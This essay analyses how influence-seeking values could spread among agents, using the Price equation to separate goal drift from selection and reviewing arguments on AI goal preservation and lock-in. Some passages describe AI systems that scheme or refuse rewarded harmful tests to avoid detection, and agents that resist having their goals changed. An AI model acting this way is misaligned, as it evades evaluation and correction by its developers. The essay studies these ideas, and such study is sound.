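# Change within agents and selection among agents as two routes to influence-seeking values

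## Two ways influence-seeking values can become common

An agent has influence-seeking values if it values influence for its own sake, where influence is the capacity to shape what happens, whether through resources, power, copies of oneself or successors. Some writers on the long-run future worry that such values could come to direct most of what exists. This might happen in two ways. Agents that now care about other things might come to care about influence, or agents that already care about influence might gain a growing share of it while every agent's values stay the same.

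For example, suppose that over thirty years a parliament fills with members who care only about holding office. Idealists may have entered and turned into careerists, or careerists may have won more elections than idealists did. The parliament looks the same either way, but a reformer would want to know which happened, because shielding sitting members from temptation does not change who wins elections.

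### Wanting influence as an end and as a means

An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of goals and can gain or lose influence, such as a person, a firm, a state, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. The agent wants everything else as a means to a final goal.

An agent that values influence as a means will give it up when that serves its goal better, while an agent that values influence as an end will give it up only to gain more influence later. The two can look the same until such a choice arises. Similarly, a miser and a person saving for a house both put money away every month, and a neighbour may be unable to tell them apart for years, until the right house comes up for sale and only the saver spends the money.

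*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives an AI system is likely to have after training, makes this distinction for a narrower kind of influence. It covers reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever inside the system led to rewarded behaviour, and uses "influence" to mean influence over what the system does once people are using it. An "influence-seeker" is a motive that favours whichever actions help it keep that influence. A "schemer" is a motive aimed at some later result, such as a great many paperclips, and it favours gaining influence as a means to that result. If there were a better way to get paperclips, such as a deal with the developers, a schemer might favour that instead and lose its place in the system.

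The essay also distinguishes both from wanting only reward. Developers can test a system by offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker declines to avoid being detected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* has a matching category, the "deployment influence seeker", which wants to be selected by whatever means, even if that means getting less reward.

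The worry is about agents that want influence for its own sake, so the definition of influence-seeking values has to strictly exclude agents that want it only as a means. If it included them, it would cover nearly every far-sighted agent, because long-term power is useful for almost any long-term goal, according to the essay on behavioural selection. Influence-seeking values would then be dominant from the start.

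Real agents often value influence both as a means and for its own sake. A politician may want office to pass a reform and also enjoy holding office. Where that matters, an analyst can replace the yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the agent's final concern is with influence. The yes-or-no version is simpler and is enough for what follows.

### What to count, and who counts as the same agent

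The quantity of interest is the share of all influence held by agents that value influence for its own sake. Counting agents would be misleading, because some have much more influence than others. If nine agents with one unit each care about art, and a tenth with 91 units cares about influence, then only a tenth of the agents value influence, but they hold 91% of it. As Andy Gardner (2020) notes in *Price's equation made clear*, population biologists may give some individuals more weight than others, for instance because they are physically larger. Here the weight is the agent's share of influence. This assumes that land, votes, money and computing power can be converted into a common unit, which is a large simplification, but any talk of agents gaining influence relative to others already depends on it.

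It is harder to say who counts as the same agent from one period to the next. People who change their values remain the same people in law and in ordinary speech. Firms replace all their staff, and a digital mind could be running as a thousand copies within a day. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves that may have different values. On this view, someone who prefers to stay childless, then has a child and comes to prize being a parent, is at least two selves inside one corporate entity. Taken strictly, the view would mean that every change of mind replaces one agent with another.

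The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank shows in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) that separating change within agents from selection among them requires only a map from the things that exist at the end of a period to the things that existed at the start. It doesn't require a theory of personal identity. The map assigns each later thing to the earlier thing it derives from, or splits it into fractions if it derives from several. The algebra works with any map, so the analyst has to choose a sensible one.

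A sensible map for influence credits holdings at the end of a period to the agent whose holdings they grew out of. If an agent makes two copies of itself, the map credits the original agent with what both copies hold. If two firms merge, the map credits each original firm with its fraction of the new one. If a rival wins influence through competition or conquest, the map credits that influence to the rival.

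The choice between following holdings and following people matters when holdings are inherited. For example, a founder holds 9 units and cares about craftsmanship, while an heir holds 1 unit and cares about influence. When the founder dies, the heir inherits everything, so the influence-valuing share rises from 10% to 100%. If we follow the holdings, we see a line of succession whose values changed, but if we follow the two people, we see the founder lose everything and the heir's holdings grow tenfold without either person changing values. Following the line is better for studying whether agents can make their goals last, because a founder who wants craftsmanship to survive has to care about what the heir wants.

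### Goal drift and distributional shift

Brian Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* is mostly about whether a future civilization could achieve goal preservation, which means that an agent keeps its final goals unchanged in itself and its successors. He draws the central contrast of this subject in a short closing discussion headed "Individual goal drift vs. distributional shift". The contrast arises from his disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had suggested that the world's mix of values might settle down once machines take on their owners' values and most new wealth comes from investment. On a simple reading, everyone could then keep the percentage of the world's resources they started with.

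Tomasik doubts that the mix of values would stay constant. Some investors will back companies that succeed, like Google, and others will back companies that fail, like Pets.com. Wars destroy capital in some places and spare it in others, and because people with similar values tend to live near each other, these losses reduce the influence of whole value systems. Coalitions also form against whoever is ahead. These events shift influence between agents without changing what any of them wants, which Tomasik calls distributional shift.

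Individual goal drift is a change in the competing values themselves. Tomasik lists evolutionary pressures, imperfect alignment of goals during self-improvement, and random change as possible causes, and finds this the more troubling of the two for anyone who hopes to affect the far future. If values stay fixed and only their shares change, people can still expect a value with more support today to have more influence later. That inference fails once the values themselves change, because the value someone worked to promote may have no adherents left.

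*Within-agent drift* here means a change over time in what one agent, or its line of successors, ultimately wants. *Selection among agents* means a change in the mix of values that happens because agents with some values gain influence faster than others. This is narrower than Tomasik's distributional shift, which also includes changes due to luck.

Neither drift nor selection favours influence-seeking values by definition. Drift has no built-in direction if it moves agents towards valuing influence as often as away from it. Selection favours agents that value influence only if they grow faster than others. An argument that influence-seeking values will become common therefore has to explain why agents drift towards those values more than away from them, or why agents that already hold them grow faster.

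The distinction affects what goal preservation could achieve. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson on AIs built so that the parts encoding their values are small, redundantly stored and protected from change. Hanson expects the values of such AIs to drift much less internally, but still to drift through "influence drift and competition". An agent that preserves its goals perfectly may still lose influence to others.

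### The Price equation

Biologists have a standard way of separating the two processes. George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and as a science journalist before turning to evolutionary theory, published it in the early 1970s. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

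For the question of influence, the symbols have these meanings:

- **z** is the trait. Give an agent z = 1 if it values influence for its own sake and z = 0 if it does not.
- **z̄** is the average of z, with each agent weighted by its share of influence. Because z is always 1 or 0, this average is simply the share of all influence in the hands of influence-valuers, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one period.
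- **w** is an agent's growth factor: the holdings on its account at the end of the period divided by its holdings at the start. An agent that grew by 10% has w = 1.10. Biologists call this fitness.
- **w̄** is the average growth factor, weighted in the same way. It equals the growth of all influence taken together.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of growth and trait, a measure of how far they go together. It is positive when influence-valuers grow faster than the rest, zero when both groups grow at the same rate, and negative when influence-valuers grow more slowly.
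- **Δz** is the difference between an agent's trait at the start and the average trait of whatever descends from it. If an agent had z = 0 and 1% of the influence descending from it is now in influence-valuing hands, its Δz is 0.01.
- **E(w Δz)** is the average of those differences, with each one multiplied by the agent's growth factor. Agents that grew a lot therefore count for more, and agents that lost everything count for nothing.

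The first part, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is the selection term and the second, E(w Δz)/w̄, is the transmission term. The transmission term covers changes of mind, imperfect copies, and successors that disobey their predecessors.

Frank's three-line derivation uses q for an agent's initial share of influence, q′ for the share of final influence that descends from that agent, and z′ for the average trait of those descendants. The change in the average trait is the sum of q′z′ minus the sum of qz. Adding and subtracting the sum of q′z splits this change into two parts. The first, the sum of (q′ − q)z, is the effect of changing shares while traits stay fixed. The second, the sum of q′(z′ − z), is the effect of changing traits, weighted by the new shares. Rewriting q′ as qw/w̄ turns these parts into the covariance and the average above.

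An agent's q′ is the share that descends from that agent, whatever the descendants want. If an agent did not value influence but some of its holdings pass to descendants that do, those holdings still count toward its q′, and the change appears in z′. This rule keeps the term for selection among agents separate from the term for change within them.

The derivation of the Price equation doesn't depend on anything specific to genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* describes the equation as also applying to learning and culture. It treats the proportion of one type in a population as a special case, which is the one needed here. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes that economists have used the equation to model the evolution of firms.

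### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 units of influence. Agents that value influence for its own sake hold 10, and agents with other final goals hold 90.

In the first case, the influence-valuers grow by 10% a period, everyone else grows by 5%, and nobody's values change. After one period the influence-valuers hold 11 units out of 105.5, so their share has risen from 10% to 10.43%. In the equation, average growth is 1.055. The average of w times z is 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.11, and subtracting 1.055 × 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.0045. Dividing by 1.055 gives 0.0043, or 0.43 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because nobody's values change. If the same growth rates continue, influence-valuers hold half of the total after 48 periods and 90% after about 95.

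In the second case, everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, but each period the agents in charge of 1% of the others' holdings come to value influence for its own sake. No resources change hands. The covariance is zero because growth is unrelated to values. The transmission term is 0.9 × 0.01, so the share rises from 10% to 10.90% in the first period. It reaches 90% after about 219 periods.

The third case combines selection and transmission. The influence-valuers grow to 11 units and the others to 94.5, and then 1% of the others, or 0.945 units, converts. The influence-valuers end with 11.945 units out of 105.5, or 11.32%. Their share rises by 1.32 percentage points, with 0.43 from selection and 0.90 from transmission. The two parts add up to 1.33 because of rounding.

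| Case | Selection term (points) | Transmission term (points) | First-period rise (points) | Periods to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth only | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | about 95 |
| Conversion only | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | about 219 |
| Both | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.32 | about 62 |

Conversion moves the share twice as fast as selection in the first period but takes more than twice as long to reach 90%, so the current size of each term is a poor guide to which will matter more later. Selection overtakes conversion because the covariance, in a form of the selection term that Gardner discusses, equals the slope of growth on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. Here the slope is the growth gap, 0.05. The variance is the influence-valuing share times the remaining share, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at the start and 0.25 when the share is one half. Selection therefore speeds up as the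 share approaches one half, where it adds about 1.16 points a period. Conversion slows from the start because fewer holdings remain to convert, and it adds only 0.5 points a period when the share is one half.

### Why the total does not show the route

Suppose an observer knows only that the influence-valuing share rose from 10% to 10.43%. This could happen if influence-valuing agents' holdings grew 10% while the others' grew 5%, if both grew equally and 0.474% of the others' holdings converted, or through many mixtures of the two. The observer can't tell which happened from the change in share alone.

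The share held by influence-valuers can stay constant even while selection favors them. If growth rates are the same as in the first case, but each period 4.1% of the influence-valuers' holdings pass to people in the same line who do not value influence for its own sake, selection adds 0.43 percentage points to the share and transmission removes 0.43. The share stays at 10% for as long as those rates last. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes a balance of the same form, between selection against a harmful gene and the mutation that keeps producing it. Someone who looked only at the steady 10% might conclude that influence-seeking has no competitive advantage, but the share would rise if inheritance became more faithful.

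Even a longer record of how common influence-seeking values are may not show whether they spread by selection or conversion. With constant rates, selection produces an S-shaped curve, while conversion rises fastest at the start. But if values spread by persuasion and influence-valuers win converts in proportion to their own share, conversion also produces an S-shaped curve, and with suitable rates it is the same curve. Telling the routes apart requires following particular agents and their successors and recording both what they hold and what they want.

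The split between selection and transmission also depends on what we treat as one agent. Suppose the 100 units are divided among ten identical firms. In each firm, one division that values influence holds 1 unit, and the other divisions together hold 9. The influence-valuing divisions grow by 10% and the rest by 5%. If the divisions are the agents, this is the same as the first case, and the whole rise of 0.43 points is selection. If the firms are the agents, they all have the same trait value, 0.1, and the same growth, 1.055. The covariance is therefore zero, and the whole rise is transmission, because each firm has come to value influence slightly more. Frank's 2011 article states the general rule that selection within a unit appears as a transmission bias one level higher.

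The behavioural selection essay describes such a case. A trained AI system contains many "cognitive patterns", computations that push its behaviour one way or another, and reinforcement learning gives more weight to the patterns whose behaviour earned reward. This is selection among the patterns, but a developer who regards the system as one agent would say that its motives have changed. The two descriptions are compatible, and the mathematics doesn't favour either. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both the adjustments of a single learner and the shifting frequencies of a population from the same equation. It therefore makes sense that Tomasik includes evolutionary pressures among the causes of individual drift, since pressure on the variants within one agent's line is both selection among the variants and drift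 in the line.

For long-run questions about who controls what, the natural unit of analysis is usually an agent together with the successors it creates, because that is the level at which an agent can try to protect its goals. Switching units halfway through an argument can make either route appear or disappear.

### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation splits a change into parts but does not identify causes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, groups it with similar splits from other fields. Demographers use Kitagawa's decomposition to divide the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their different age structures and a part due to different risks at each age. Economists use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part that goes with differences in, say, education and a part that goes with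 different pay for the same education. The second part may reflect discrimination or something the economist left out of the regression. Frank argues that all these splits are pure algebra and hold without causal assumptions. The analyst adds those assumptions by interpreting the terms as effects and specifying what would stay fixed in an imagined comparison.

The selection term can therefore be positive even when a value does nothing for its holders. If the influence-valuers in the example all happened to own land in a booming region and nobody else did, they would still grow by 10% against 5% for everyone else, and the covariance would still be 0.0045. Frank's 2012 article describes a remedy, which is to model growth as depending on several things at once, here values and location, each with its own coefficient. That works only if the records include some influence-valuers who don't own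 land in the region or some landowners there who don't value influence. Without such cases, no statistical method can separate the effect of values from the effect of location.

Luck also affects the covariance. If the influence-valuers happened to back Google and the others Pets.com, the selection term for that period would be large but of little use in predicting the next one. Gardner instead uses expected growth, averaged over the ways the period might have gone, in place of realized growth. This removes chance from the selection term but requires a model of what might have happened.

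The division between the two terms is also partly a matter of convention. In the version above, the transmission term gives more weight to agents that grew. Frank's 2012 article derives an alternative in which transmission is the plain average change in trait, and growth affects only the selection term. Applied to the third case, the alternative gives 0.42 points to selection and 0.90 to transmission, almost the same as before. The gap can be wide in other settings, such as when some agents' values change drastically before they go bankrupt during the period. These agents count fully in the plain average but not at all in the weighted one, because no influence descends from them. The weighted version seems better for tracking shares of influence.

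Both versions assume that all influence at the end of a period derives from someone who held influence at the start. Entrants from outside the system break that assumption, and Frank shows how an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith accounts for them with a third term. If newcomers hold 5% of influence at the end of a period, and 40% of that belongs to newcomers who value influence, the newcomers add 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 1.5 percentage points, to the influence-valuing share, which began at 10%. The ordinary selection and transmission terms then apply to the other 95%. In the example, the newcomers' effect would outweigh both routes together, and it would be wrong to count them as converts or as winners of a competition.

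Critics have drawn harsher conclusions from the equation's emptiness. Nowak and Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues compare it to advising a footballer to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank, who had already used the word "tautology", accepts it but replies that restating a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see. Gardner responds to the football joke that a child learning the game does need to know that the aim is to outscore the other side. The critics are right that nobody should expect a prediction from the equation alone, but it is useful as a definition of two things that people often confuse.

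The same limit applies to forecasts, because one period's result does not provide the growth factors and pattern of descent needed to calculate the next. The figures of 95 and 219 periods rest on the added assumption that the growth gap and the conversion rate stay constant indefinitely. Agents that could protect their goals might reduce the conversion rate to zero, and rivals that learned to match the influence-valuers' methods might close the growth gap.

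## The view that agents able to protect their goals will do so

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect very capable agents to keep their final goals fixed without being told to. If these writers are right, agents that care about art or craftsmanship today will not come to care about influence, and neither will the successors they build. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it the form that most later writers discuss.

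### How the argument goes

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) starts with systems that pursue goals and can improve themselves. Such a system has reason to study its own workings and clarify what it wants. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of Omohundro's talk on the same material, gives the example of a chess-playing system that should also play checkers. Before each move, it has to decide which game to play and how much each game counts. Once it has settled such trade-offs, it can express them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

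The system can then apply its utility function to any choice, including whether to let someone rewrite the function. In an example of Omohundro's that Tomasik quotes, an arsonist wants to make a book-loving agent enjoy burning books. The altered agent would burn the books it now protects and enjoy it, but its present utility function counts books and gives no weight to that pleasure. By that standard the change is a disaster, so the agent will go to great lengths to prevent it.

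In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the same conclusion from two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. Bostrom counts goal preservation among those means, along with survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

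The argument assumes an agent that has a final goal about the future and ranks its options by how well they serve its current goal. The agent foresees that its later self, or a successor it builds, will act on whatever goal it has then. If that goal were different, the later agent would probably do less for the current one. The agent therefore prefers to keep its goal and does so if it can. This applies only to final goals. An agent whose final goal is to protect books, for example, should drop its old methods when it finds a better one, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their subgoals routinely.

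The argument needs three things to be true of the agent:

- **Concern for the future.** An agent that cares only about the next minute loses nothing if its goals change an hour from now.
- **Foresight.** The agent has to predict that a promotion, a merger or a round of training will change what it wants. Slow changes are easy to miss.
- **Ability to inspect and control itself.** The agent has to notice a change in its goals and be able to stop or reverse it. Someone who fears that wealth will make them greedy can't look up the greed in their own brain or restore last year's brain from a backup. A software agent might be able to do both.

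Agents that lack one of these, as people usually do, may lose goals they would have liked to keep.

Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival. An AI that wants paperclips has little reason to mind being switched off if an exact copy carries on, but strong reason to mind surviving with a different goal. He suggests that in a population of software agents that copy themselves, swap memories and rebuild their own minds, it may be more useful to track "teleological threads" (processes with the same final values) than bodies or personalities.

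However, that would be a poor way to assign influence in the Price equation. If a thread ends whenever its goal changes, no thread can ever change its goal, so the transmission term is zero by definition and every conversion appears as one thread losing influence to another. To find out whether agents keep their goals, we have to track something that can persist through a change of goals, such as a line of holdings.

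### When a rational agent would change its goals

Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions, but allows for exceptions. The most extreme is a system that values only the time during which its own utility function is zero for every outcome, so it can get what it values only by replacing its current utility function.

Bostrom gives less exotic exceptions, in which an agent may have reason to change its goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that values compassion. It may delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and is very unlikely ever to matter. Other agents may have preferences about its goals, and it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. If others can see its goals, it may gain by changing them. For example, an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others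 verify this, can make deals that nobody would otherwise offer it.

Threats provide another example. An AI that wants paperclips and gives in to any sufficiently large threat will attract blackmailers. If it visibly rewrites its goals so that giving in becomes terrible by its own standards, blackmailers have nothing to gain, and there may be more paperclips in the end.

This exception could lead an agent to value influence for its own sake. A state that wants land only for the prosperity it brings might give up a poor province to avoid a war, so it would be easier to bully than a state that visibly prizes every acre. A ruler who cared only about prosperity might therefore choose a successor who cares about territory. But an agent with visible goals can also gain by caring less about influence, because others may prefer partners who don't want to dominate them. The exceptions mean that even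 ideal agents' goals may drift somewhat, in a direction that depends on what other agents reward.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely on means-rationality, since they are supposed to hold whatever the agent's ends are. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal does not involve failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has. Southan summarised the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as Rhyss.

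Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she doesn't paint, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she has worked towards the goal on every day she had it. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they deny that giving it up is a mistake.

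Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she wants the wall to be blue and knows it will stay unfinished unless she presses. Southan and colleagues answer that the wall goes unfinished only after she has dropped the goal, so she never fails at a goal she still has. But the critics think she is irrational because she doesn't take a necessary means to her goal, and this can happen long before any failure, as when someone leaves home to cross a desert without water.

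This is partly a disagreement about how an agent should score a future in which its goals have changed. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will make ten today whatever it decides. If it keeps its goal, it will make ten more tomorrow. If it changes its goal to making cakes, it will make thirty cakes tomorrow and no paperclips.

| How the agent scores the future | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | What it does |
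|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, its present goal | 20 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| Whatever it wants at the time | 20 | 40 | Switches |
| Failures at a goal it still has | 0 | 0 | Either |

Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind an agent that scores the future by its present goal. An agent that scored the future by whatever goal it would have then would rewrite itself to want whatever is easiest to get. Southan and colleagues are closer to the view that an agent can keep or switch its goal without violating any requirement of rationality. They don't claim that agents will rewrite themselves in this way.

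Some human desires work like the last row. A hungry person wants to eat but doesn't mind if the hunger passes. But a parent would refuse a pill that removed their concern for their child, because the pill would do nothing for the child. The critics seem right about goals of this second kind, which are about how the world turns out rather than about satisfying a desire while it lasts. An agent that gives up such a goal serves it less well than one that keeps it.

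The timing problem shows that the argument for goal preservation needs an extra premise about the kind of goal an agent has. That premise may well hold for many of the agents people build, since people often want systems that work towards distant results. But the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to cover every possible superintelligence, and with this premise the argument no longer does.

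### How strong the tendency is

An agent can have some reason to protect its goals but stronger reasons to do something else. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how often an agent would act on the first reason. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. A function represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out, based on how much she wants it. Gallow draws this function at random, presents Sia with a choice and works out which option she would probably take.

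If Sia's desires are random, we can predict very little about a single choice between two acts. She takes the act with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities she assigns to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If we reverse the sign of every utility, she takes the other act, so every set of desires that favours one act has an opposite set that favours the other. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each of them.

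Keeping one's desires has an advantage when one will face a later choice. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, one worth 10 by her present desires and the other worth 0. If she keeps those desires, she will get the 10. If random new desires replace them, she is equally likely to choose either outcome, so the expected value by her present desires is 5. The same is true whichever outcome she prefers now, so we can expect her to keep her desires even if we don't know what they are.

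Gallow finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving desires, as Bostrom conjectured. It also favours acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later, but he finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. On his analysis, goal preservation is better supported than most of Bostrom's list.

A bias in Gallow's sense, though, means only that Sia is more likely to choose an act than some of the alternatives. She may still be more likely than not to do something else. Sometimes changing her goals is the best way to serve them. Suppose Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one will change her back. If she protects her goal by refusing to press the left button, she gets no presses. If she presses it, she will press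 it again every other turn.

Gallow also criticises the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire would help him reach his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money is not worth the time it would take. Likewise, an agent that could lower its risk of goal drift from 1% to 0.1% might decline if the protection took half its resources. Whether able agents will protect their goals therefore depends a great deal on how much they would have to give up to do so.

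### Whether protection could work

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in detail that protecting goals could take few resources and be very reliable. They consider institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that such an institution could faithfully pursue a complex set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely.

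An institution first has to record its values in enough detail to apply them to new cases. Writing is not good enough, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma created by a new technology. An AGI-run institution could instead store and consult whole minds, either emulations of its founders' brains or AI systems that had studied the founders' views at length.

A stored mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, a few of which will flip by accident. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and regularly reset each digit to the value that most copies have. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong in about 0.03% of checks with three copies, about one in 100,000 with five, and about one in two billion with eleven. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the risk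 falls exponentially with the number of copies, and that more efficient codes give the same protection with much less storage.

The institution can protect its computations in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. To keep the overall risk of error constant, a computation with *w* operations then needs about *w* log *w* operations in total. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, this repetition is practical even for enormous computations.

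These methods assume that errors are independent, but an earthquake can destroy every machine in a building at once. An institution could guard against that by spreading copies across the Earth and later across space, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

But error correction only prevents damage to the data. An AI that works in the world has to learn, and what it learns might change its values even if every computation is correct. Human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, with no separate part that holds the goals. If AI systems are similar, new experiences could occasionally shift their values.

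Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks for this case. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, which have had no chance to drift, and explain the situation to each in a different order. If the order changes their answers, something other than the original values has affected them. Systems that have to learn a lot on the job could work under supervisors that have learned less and can stop anything catastrophic. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If some line of thought kept corrupting them, it could forbid that line of thought and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether. Given these options, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

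This argument depends on the institution being able to build AI that shares its values, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues expect that people could solve the problem with enough time and investment, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without losing to rivals. The case is therefore weaker for agents that have rivals. A firm or state under pressure can't stop learning, and it may not be able to afford a supervisor for every worker. Tomasik likewise expects that competing AI systems may have to improve themselves quickly and so preserve their goals less reliably.

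Even a very rare mistake can become likely over a long series of self-modifications. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI should prove that each change it makes to itself is correct, because otherwise it is practically certain to go wrong somewhere in a billion changes. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, failure is almost certain. At one in a billion, the chance of at least one corruption is still about 63%. Tomasik doubts that such proofs will be possible for AI systems that learn in ways nobody can interpret. The institution's checks might catch a corrupted successor before it takes over, but they would have to work nearly every time.

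On the other hand, goal preservation may need to succeed only once. Tomasik compares it to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around at random may eventually fall in and then stay there unless something outside knocks it out. Values could therefore drift for a long time before they become fixed, and by then they may be very different from today's.

### What protecting goals does not change

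Suppose the argument is sound and the protection works. Each protected agent, along with its successors, then ends every period with the values it had at the start. In the Price equation, Δz is zero for that agent, so it adds nothing to the transmission term. The whole term is zero if every agent is protected. Otherwise, the unprotected agents still contribute to it, in proportion to how much influence descends from them.

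The selection term doesn't contain Δz, so an argument that agents keep their goals gives no information about whether agents that value influence for its own sake grow faster than others.

In the worked example, with both faster growth and a 1% conversion rate, the influence-valuers reached 90% after about 62 periods. If goal protection cuts the conversion rate to 0.1%, they reach 90% after about 89 periods. If it stops conversion entirely, they still reach 90% after about 95 periods, and the artists and craftsmen lose most of their influence even though they keep their values.

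Protection could also make things worse for the others if it slows their growth. Suppose nobody converts, but protecting their goals lowers the others' growth from 5% to 4% per period, while the influence-valuers keep their goals without growing more slowly. The influence-valuers then reach 90% after about 79 periods instead of 95.

Goal preservation also protects influence-seeking values. In the earlier case where influence-valuers' share stayed at 10%, they grew faster than other agents, but some of their successors did not share their values, and this cancelled out the gain. Influence-valuers would have the same reason as anyone else to want successors who share their values. If they learned how to ensure this, their share would begin to rise.

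An agent that foresees losing influence to rivals has a reason to try to prevent this, since it will be able to do less for its goal. But keeping enough resources and power to achieve a goal is a separate task from preserving the goal, and an agent can attempt it and still fall behind.

Hanson's remark about AIs with protected values, which Tomasik quotes, comes from the 2018 Overcoming Bias post *On Value Drift*. Hanson uses "value drift" for any change in the values that shape the world, and lists several causes. Two of them change what agents want. In "internal drift", the values of a creature such as a human change in complex ways, and in "culture drift", many creatures' values change together. Two others change how much influence agents have. In "competition", some values consistently win important contests and become more common, and in "influence drift", agents gain and lose influence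 at random.

Protecting an AI's values would reduce only internal drift and culture drift. Competition and influence drift would still appear in the selection term period after period, though influence drift would appear only as luck. Hanson suggests that preventing both would take something like a world government, which he considers too hard and dangerous to attempt for now.

Finnveden and colleagues also treat the two problems separately. They suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default if, among other conditions, people can easily and stably align AI systems with any goal, and these systems are equally good at gaining resources and power whatever their final goals are. The second condition would mostly stop some values from outcompeting others. They think past technologies did not meet it. Farming brought larger groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, which they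 think probably moved values away from egalitarianism. They say a new technology can have this effect both by giving people with the favoured values more influence and by leading other people to adopt the more useful practices. Even if perfect goal preservation had kept committed egalitarians from changing their minds, their more hierarchical neighbours could still have outgrown them.

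## The view that limited agents can come to value influence for its own sake

The argument for goal preservation applies to agents that can foresee and prevent changes in their goals. A *limited agent* learns, makes mistakes, and cannot fully inspect or control its own motives. People, firms, and today's AI systems are all limited agents. Some writers think such an agent could begin by seeking influence as a means to something else and end up wanting it for its own sake, without deciding to.

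### How a means becomes an end

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use the term intrinsification for the process by which an agent comes to value something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. Their main example is money, which people first want for what it buys. Buying something they want produces a reward signal in the brain, and the brain comes to associate money with that signal because the two usually occur together. With enough repetition, getting money produces the signal even if the person buys nothing. They cite experiments in which receiving money activated adults' reward systems in the same way as pleasant tastes or smells.

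They suggest that reinforcement learning could have the same effect on an AI system. If gaining power repeatedly went along with completing tasks and earning reward, the system might come to want power in general, including kinds that don't help with its tasks. They call their discussion of goal drift speculative. They also note that many influential people want power for its own sake, but this could be because power changes people or because people who want power are more likely to get it.

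The brain experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Getting money is good news for anyone who plans to spend it, so we would expect a reward signal even in someone who wants money only as a means. As with the miser and the saver, we can tell wanting money for its own sake from wanting it as a means only when the money stops being useful.

Suppose an agent keeps a score for how good it is to have money, starting at 0. Each time it gets money and buys something worth 10, the score moves a tenth of the way towards 10. It reaches 6.5 after ten purchases and 8.8 after twenty. If money then stops buying anything, each useless payment moves the score a tenth of the way back to 0, and after twenty of them it falls to 1.1. The agent keeps seeking money for a while after it becomes useless, but it loses the habit as quickly as it gained it.

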